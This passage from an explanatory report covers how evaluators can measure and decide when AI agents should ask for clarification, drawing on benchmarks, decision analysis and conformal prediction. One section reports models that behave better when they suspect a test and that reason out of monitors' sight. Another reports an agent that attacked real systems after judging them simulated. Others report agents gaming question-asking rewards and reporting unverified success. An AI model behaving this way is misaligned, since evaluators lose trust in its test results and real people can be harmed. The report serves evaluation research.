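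Trials with nothing added reveal a model that always says yes. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up, the model is told that nothing is added in half of the trials. Planting gaps in some requests and leaving others complete serves the same purpose.

The result supports the modest claim that a model's report about itself can sometimes depend on what is happening inside it. Lindsey also warns that some details, such as the model calling an injected thought "overly intense", may be embellishments prompted by the question. An agent's report that it is unsure therefore deserves more trust than its explanation of why. The injected concept was also inside the model, while the office worker's intent is not, so noticing an injected thought is no evidence that a model could notice it had misunderstood the request.

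### Agents that build on their own mistakes

An agent's unreliable report that it is done does more harm when other work depends on it. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source projects. Each request starts a new conversation with the code the previous one left. The agent submits its work when it believes it has finished. Hidden tests then check the code, but the agent never learns the result.

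On average, the agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time and 51% of the chains. This drop is less dramatic than it looks, because an agent that gets each request right 95% of the time would get 20 in a row right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), even if no mistake affected later work. The agents got through 39% of the chains without a failure, which is close to that figure. The 51% also includes chains in which the agent had repaired its mistakes by the end.

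Better evidence comes from giving agents the same request on different versions of the code. They failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often on code that contained an unnoticed mistake than on the developers' own code. They also rarely went back to fix things, and repaired only 14 to 33% of the failed tests.

The agents submitted work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake. Asking an agent to review finished code was little better. Ten models each judged 2,180 implementations, half of which were wrong, and were right 53% of the time. The lenient reviewers accepted 77–95% of the wrong code, and the strict ones rejected 41–58% of the correct code. The gap between a model's rejection rates for wrong and correct code was never more than 15 percentage points. For the flags raised by the made-up invoice agent in the table, the gap is 33 points (50%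 minus 17%), so that agent is better at spotting its misunderstandings than these real models are at spotting faulty code.

A single "verification failed" message with no hint about what was wrong, followed by one repair attempt, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. The repair attempts also introduced some new faults, but where the repair worked, the next request succeeded as often as if the mistake had never happened. Cuadron and Gupta recommend that users try out each result before asking for anything that builds on it.

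BOBA measures whether code passes fixed tests, not whether the agent understood what the user wanted. An agent may well find it harder to catch a misread request, because its own checks rely on the same misreading. For example, an agent might mistakenly archive some of this tax year's invoices and report success. If the office worker then asks for a summary of the year's spending based on the folder, the summary will also be wrong because those invoices will be missing.

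### Asking for show

Once a developer trains an agent on one of these measures, a good score becomes weaker evidence of understanding. An agent rewarded for flagging gaps may learn that asking about short requests earns points, and ask even when the answer would change nothing. To raise Ask-F1, HiL-Bench used a reward that already favoured asking.

Counting questions won't expose this. *CLEAT* (2026), a method for training agents to clarify, compares how often agents ask about vague requests with how often they decide correctly whether to ask, across both vague and clear requests. It finds that agents with similar asking rates can differ substantially in judgment. Its own agent asked questions on 85.6% of the vague requests in IN3 and made the right decision on 84.0% of all requests. In the version of IN3 used for CLAIM, 88% of the requests were vague. If the mix was the same here, an agent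 that asked every time would have been right on 88% of requests, more than CLEAT's agent, without judging whether any of them were vague.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) suggests a better reward, which depends on how much the user's reply helps:

Value of a question = log P(right answer, given the reply) − log P(right answer, without the reply)

If the reply raises the probability of the right answer from 0.4 to 0.8, the question scores log₂(0.8/0.4) = 1 bit. If the reply doesn't change the probability, the question scores zero. A separate model that stays fixed during training supplies the probabilities, so the agent can't raise its score by changing the scorer.

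This shows that a reply was informative, but not that the agent used it, and Qwen 3 Coder sometimes seemed not to. An evaluator can test for this by running the same conversation twice with different replies. If the office worker says "archive" in one copy and "delete" in the other, the two plans should differ. If they don't, the agent asked the question but didn't use the answer. The evaluator should also keep some gaps out of training, including kinds that the developer never used.

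### When the agent suspects a test

An agent may be more careful in an evaluation than at work. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

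*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It also reports that Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, and that GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. An evaluator who searches an agent's written reasoning for signs of doubt may therefore find none, even if the agent weighed two readings of the request.

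A model can think about a test without behaving differently because of it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points to a stricter measure in Anthropic's own report on Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge model linked internal signs of test awareness to a substantive choice. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about the size or direction of these effects.

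In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

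An evaluator can run the same 100 requests with and without a line telling the agent it is being tested, then compare how many of its misunderstandings the agent flags. If it flags 50% without the line and 80% with it, the 80% figure is a poor guide to ordinary work. Equal figures are only weakly reassuring, because an agent that already suspects a test has no reason to behave differently when told about it.

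An agent that suspects it is being tested can also act differently from what it says. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real people's software during a security test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. An agent could similarly confirm that it must not delete any invoices, then decide that the folder is only a test copy and delete them. The evaluator should therefore compare the agent's report with its actions, and make the copy of the folder look as ordinary as possible.

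Results from real use are harder to distort in this way. The office can log every flag and every later correction, and recalculate the misunderstanding rate among unflagged requests each month. This rate will be too low because users miss some mistakes, so someone should also check a random sample of the unflagged requests by hand. If the rate is well above the 29% from the test, the agent was probably more careful during the test, or the requests have become harder.

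## Deciding when understanding is sufficient to act

An agent that misunderstands 29% of the requests it doesn't flag may be good enough for moving invoices, which somebody can move back, but not for deleting them. So no understanding score is high enough by itself to justify acting. The decision also depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much trouble it would be to ask for clarification.

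### What a question is worth

Decision analysis, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, combines these costs in one formula:

Net value of a question = expected value of the best action after the answer − expected value of the best action now − cost of asking

If the result is above zero, the agent should ask. The agent doesn't know the answer in advance, so the first term is an average over the possible answers, weighted by how likely each is.

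Ronald Howard set out the idea of putting a value on information in "Information Value Theory" (1966). Eric Horvitz applied similar reasoning to software assistants in "Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces" (1999), where "mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the program can take the next step. Two of his principles, as quoted by Pranav M R and colleagues, concern "uncertainty about a user's goals" and using "dialog to resolve key uncertainties", while considering how disruptive the interruption would be. His program LookOut read a user's email and estimated how likely the user was to want help scheduling a meeting. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead.

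### Two thresholds for the invoices

Suppose a question to the office worker costs 1, a wrong permanent deletion costs 200, and a wrong move that somebody can reverse costs 5. If the agent has misunderstood with probability p, and the answer would remove all doubt, asking saves p × loss on average. The agent should ask when:

p > cost of asking ÷ loss

The agent should ask first if its chance of error is above 1/200 for a deletion or 1/5 for a reversible move. If the chance is 10%, it should move the invoices without asking, because the expected loss is 0.5, which is less than the loss of 1 from asking. It should ask before deleting them, because the expected loss is 20.

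Many answers remove only part of the doubt. The worker may reply in a hurry, or approve a restatement without noticing that it is wrong. If the answer removes a share r of the doubt, the threshold becomes cost of asking ÷ (r × loss).

| Ask if the chance of error is above | Answer removes all the doubt | Answer removes half the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent deletion (loss 200) | 1/200 (0.5%) | 1/100 (1%) |
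| Reversible move (loss 5) | 1/5 (20%) | 2/5 (40%) |

For a reversible move, a 29% chance of error falls between the two thresholds. If the worker will answer carefully, the agent should ask first; otherwise it should go ahead.

A higher threshold doesn't make acting safer. If the same agent is about to delete files and asking a question halves its doubt, it still has a 14.5% chance of error and an expected loss of 29. The question was well worth asking, but the agent should ask again or archive the files instead of deleting them.

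An answer is also worth more if the agent can reuse it. With a 10% chance of error, the agent doesn't need to ask before a single reversible clear-out. But if the office makes the same request every month and nobody would notice the mistake, the expected loss over a year is 6, so the agent should ask the first time and save the answer.

### Why uncertainty alone doesn't settle it

An agent can be very unsure and still have no reason to ask. Suppose it assigns a probability of 70% to "archive" and 30% to "delete", an entropy of 0.88 bits. If archiving files the worker wanted deleted carries a loss of only 2, archiving everything has an expected loss of 0.6, which is less than the loss from asking a question.

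Now suppose the worker has explicitly asked for deletion, and the agent is 99% sure of the cut-off date. The entropy is only 0.08 bits, but the expected loss from deleting is 2, so the agent should ask.

The thresholds are only as reliable as the estimate of p. Agents' stated confidence has been wrong by tens of percentage points in many tests, so it is too inaccurate to distinguish a 0.4% risk from a 0.6% one. Testing the agent to estimate p is slow. By the 3 ÷ n rule, showing that the error rate is below 20% takes about 15 cases without an error, but showing that it is below 0.5% takes about 600. Few offices will run that many, so the sensible default is for the agent to ask before every permanent deletion.

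This may cause fewer interruptions than it seems. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents using its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. However, a model did the labelling, and an agent that emails customers all day would have a much higher rate.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction controls the error rate without assuming the model's probabilities are accurate. It produces a list of options that contains the right one at a rate chosen in advance. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used it in a system called KnowNo. In one example, someone tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

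1. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The researchers have already collected a set of calibration cases, typically 400, and labelled the right option in each. The score for a case is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option.
4. They choose an acceptable error rate, such as 10%, and find the score that about 90% of the calibration cases don't exceed.
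5. In a new case, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 minus that score. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts. Otherwise it asks a person.

Suppose the score in step 4 is 0.85, so the cut-off is a probability of 0.15. If an invoice agent gives "archive" a probability of 0.70, "delete" 0.20 and "leave in place" 0.10, the first two meet the cut-off, so it asks the user which one they meant. If the probabilities are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, only "archive" meets the cut-off, so the agent archives the files.

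The right option will then be on the list in at least 90% of new cases, even if the model is badly overconfident. A worse model gets a lower cut-off, so its lists are longer and it asks more questions. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, KnowNo reached the chosen success rates with 10–24% less human help than the methods they compared it with.

A 95% guarantee at each step of a ten-step task could mean only a 60% chance that all ten lists contain the right option (0.95¹⁰). KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole tasks, using the step where the model gave the right option its lowest probability.

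The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. If an office labels 400 requests from its accounts team and then gives the agent to the sales team, the guarantee no longer applies. It also depends on the person picking the right option whenever it is on the list. Because the 90% is an average over all cases, all the failures could involve the client in dispute.

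Hidden exceptions also affect the cut-off. When the model's list of options leaves out the exception, the right option is "an option not listed here", which may have a probability close to zero. If more than a tenth of the calibration cases are like this, the cut-off drops so low that the agent asks almost every time. Asking this often would be annoying, but it is right for an agent that misses so many exceptions.

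Strict guarantees need a lot of data. Ren and colleagues tighten the cut-off so that they can be 99% confident in the guarantee for the particular calibration cases they collected. With 400 cases, the lowest error rate this method can guarantee is about 1.1%. Guaranteeing the 0.5% threshold for deletion would take about 920 cases.

Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions and relax the assumption about new cases. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the planning model with conformal prediction in mind, which shortens the lists and reduces requests for help. Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, warn that the guarantees "collapse" when the environment changes. They plan robots' movements with a robust form of conformal prediction that allows for some mismatch between the data and reality, and show in a simulator that this method stays safe under several kinds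 of change. The method may not carry over to an office, because a change in what people mean by their requests is probably harder to model than a change in how obstacles move.

### When to check during a long task

Horvitz's model covers single decisions, but an agent may take dozens of steps, and a mistake in one can spoil all the later ones. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise agents. Seven were unhappy with checking only at the end. When a result looked wrong, people usually searched from the beginning for the first mistake, corrected it, and waited while the agent redid the rest.

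The researchers built a model that schedules checks to minimise the expected total time. Every check takes time, but a late check leaves more steps to search and redo. The model works backwards from the last step, calculating the best next checkpoint from each position. In a five-step example, the first two steps are right 70% of the time and the others 85–90%. After a check at step 2, the model schedules the next at step 3 and the last at step 5.

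Forty-eight people then supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. They supervised each kind of task once with scheduled checks and once with a single check at the end. The agent made its mistake at the same point both times.

| Where the mistake was | Change in total time with scheduled checks |
|---|---|
| Early | about −29% |
| Middle | about −2% |
| Late | +4.5% |
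| All tasks | −13.5% (from 265 to 229 seconds) |

Most participants (39 of 48) also preferred scheduled checks. A misread request is the earliest mistake an agent can make, so the large saving for early mistakes supports checking the agent's understanding at the start.

The 13.5% figure is probably too high for ordinary use, because the comparison covers only runs in which the agent made a mistake. By the researchers' estimates of reliability, about a third of runs would have no mistakes, and extra checks would slow those runs down. More reliable agents also need fewer checks. In a 16-step task, the model schedules a check after nearly every step if each step is right 70% of the time, but only one check, at the end, if each step is right 99% of the time.

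If an agent deletes files, that single check would come after the deletion. The model includes only time. Zhou and colleagues suggest exploring mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, even when the agent seems accurate. In the invoice task, the worker should at least see the list of files before the agent moves any of them and again before it deletes any.

### A score that charges for questions

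Some evaluators want a single number that rewards accuracy and penalises interruptions. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, who are not the group that tested people on flawed plans, propose one for household robots:

Clarification Utility = accuracy ÷ (1 + questions per task)

Suppose one agent never asks questions and is right 60% of the time, while another asks one question per task and is always right. The first scores 0.60 and the second scores 1 ÷ 2 = 0.50. By this measure, an agent that is right more than half the time without asking would lower its score by asking a question on every task, even if it then got every task right.

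He and colleagues acknowledge that the metric gives every question the same cost. Like Ask-F1, it also fixes the trade-off between questions and mistakes in advance. An evaluator who knows the costs can simply add them up:

| Average loss per task | Never asks, 60% right | Always asks, 100% right |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent deletion | 0.4 × 200 = 80 | 1 |
| Reversible move | 0.4 × 5 = 2 | 1 |

The agent that asks does better in both cases, although its Clarification Utility is lower.

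In the PACT experiments, a robot helped ten simulated people over several days. Before acting, it could ask about the person's general aim or the specific help they needed. Robots generally did better when they could ask. A model prompted with two examples asked the most and was quite accurate, but two trained versions achieved strong accuracy with fewer questions. The trained versions often asked a lot at first and less as they learned the person's routines, which makes sense when an answer stays useful for days.

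One of the trained versions learned from rewards that discouraged asking. It earned 1 point for correctly acting without a question and lost 1 for failing to ask when it should have. Every question incurred a penalty, but a necessary one also earned 1 point. Even with the penalty set to zero, asking scores better on average than acting only if the chance of error is above one in three. That threshold may be fine for a robot that might fetch the wrong cup, but it is far too high for deleting records.

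The other trained version calculated its threshold the same way as for the invoices, dividing the cost of asking by the cost of a mistake. But it compared the result with the model's probability of choosing to ask, which isn't the same as the model's chance of being wrong.

### Training on the difference a question makes

*CLEAT*, the method for training agents to clarify, estimates the value of a question by running the task from the same point in a conversation several times with the question and several times without it, keeping the simulated user's goal the same. The value is the difference between the average results. In the runs without the question, the agent can still ask questions later, so the estimate includes only what this question adds.

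This also shows whether the agent can use the answer. A question is worth nothing to an agent that ignores the reply, however informative the reply is. A small model learns to predict the difference, and the agent asks when the prediction is above zero.

The method had the highest average score in all ten tests, which used Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The size of the lead varied a lot:

| | Untrained | Best other method | *CLEAT* |
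|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 26.7% | 50.5% | 63.7% |
| Deciding whether a request is vague (IN3) | 65.7% | 77.5% | 84.0% |
| Airline service | 23.8% | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Telecoms service | 20.0% | 24.2% | 24.9% |

The gain in travel planning is large. The gains in airline and telecoms service are smaller than the variation between the three training runs, so they could easily be due to chance.

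The researchers also tried steering the training towards questions that would reveal the most about the user's goal. This scored 23.3% on airline tasks, compared with 26.7% with no steering and 35.0% when they steered by value. One possible reason is that informative questions used up turns the agent needed for the work.

On a set of problems with missing information, even the trained agent filled every gap in only 35%. It answered 48% correctly, so it got some right without fully understanding the request.

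All the users were simulated, and the agent had to choose its questions from a limited menu. Training with simulated users can carry over to real ones, as it did in the 76-person trial by Pranav M R and colleagues, but nobody can rerun a real conversation to see what would have happened without the question. An evaluator can still test the agent on a copy of the folder, with and without the worker's recorded answer. If the agent takes the same actions both times, the question wasn't worth the worker's time.

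### How often an agent asks in practice

Anthropic also analysed 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted it more on complex tasks, but the increase was smaller. According to the software company Cosmic, Claude Code asked a clarifying question in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals, and users interrupted it in 7.1%. A turn is everything the agent does between starting work and stopping.

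Anthropic interprets the pattern as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty. It adds that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode may affect how often Claude asks.

Longer turns could produce the same pattern even if the agent had no awareness of what it had misunderstood. Suppose an agent asks a question at random after 1% of its steps. It would ask in 5% of five-step turns and 14% of fifteen-step turns, so the share of turns with a question would nearly triple on the longer tasks.

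The reasons for stopping are more informative than the rates. Claude, which also did the labelling, attributed 35% of its own stops to offering a choice between approaches and only 13% to clarifying a vague or incomplete request. Users made 32% of their interruptions to supply missing technical context or corrections. In some of those cases, Claude probably failed to ask a question that would have helped.

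More experienced users interrupted Claude more often than new users did, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, but they also let it run without approval in more of their sessions. A low interruption rate can therefore mean that the agent understands its users, or that they haven't learned when to step in.

To judge whether the agent asked the right questions, an evaluator can randomly sample questions from the logs and check whether each answer changed what the agent did, and whether the mistake it prevented would have been worse than the interruption. The evaluator should also sample turns in which the agent asked nothing and have the user check the results, because a count of questions leaves out the ones the agent failed to ask.
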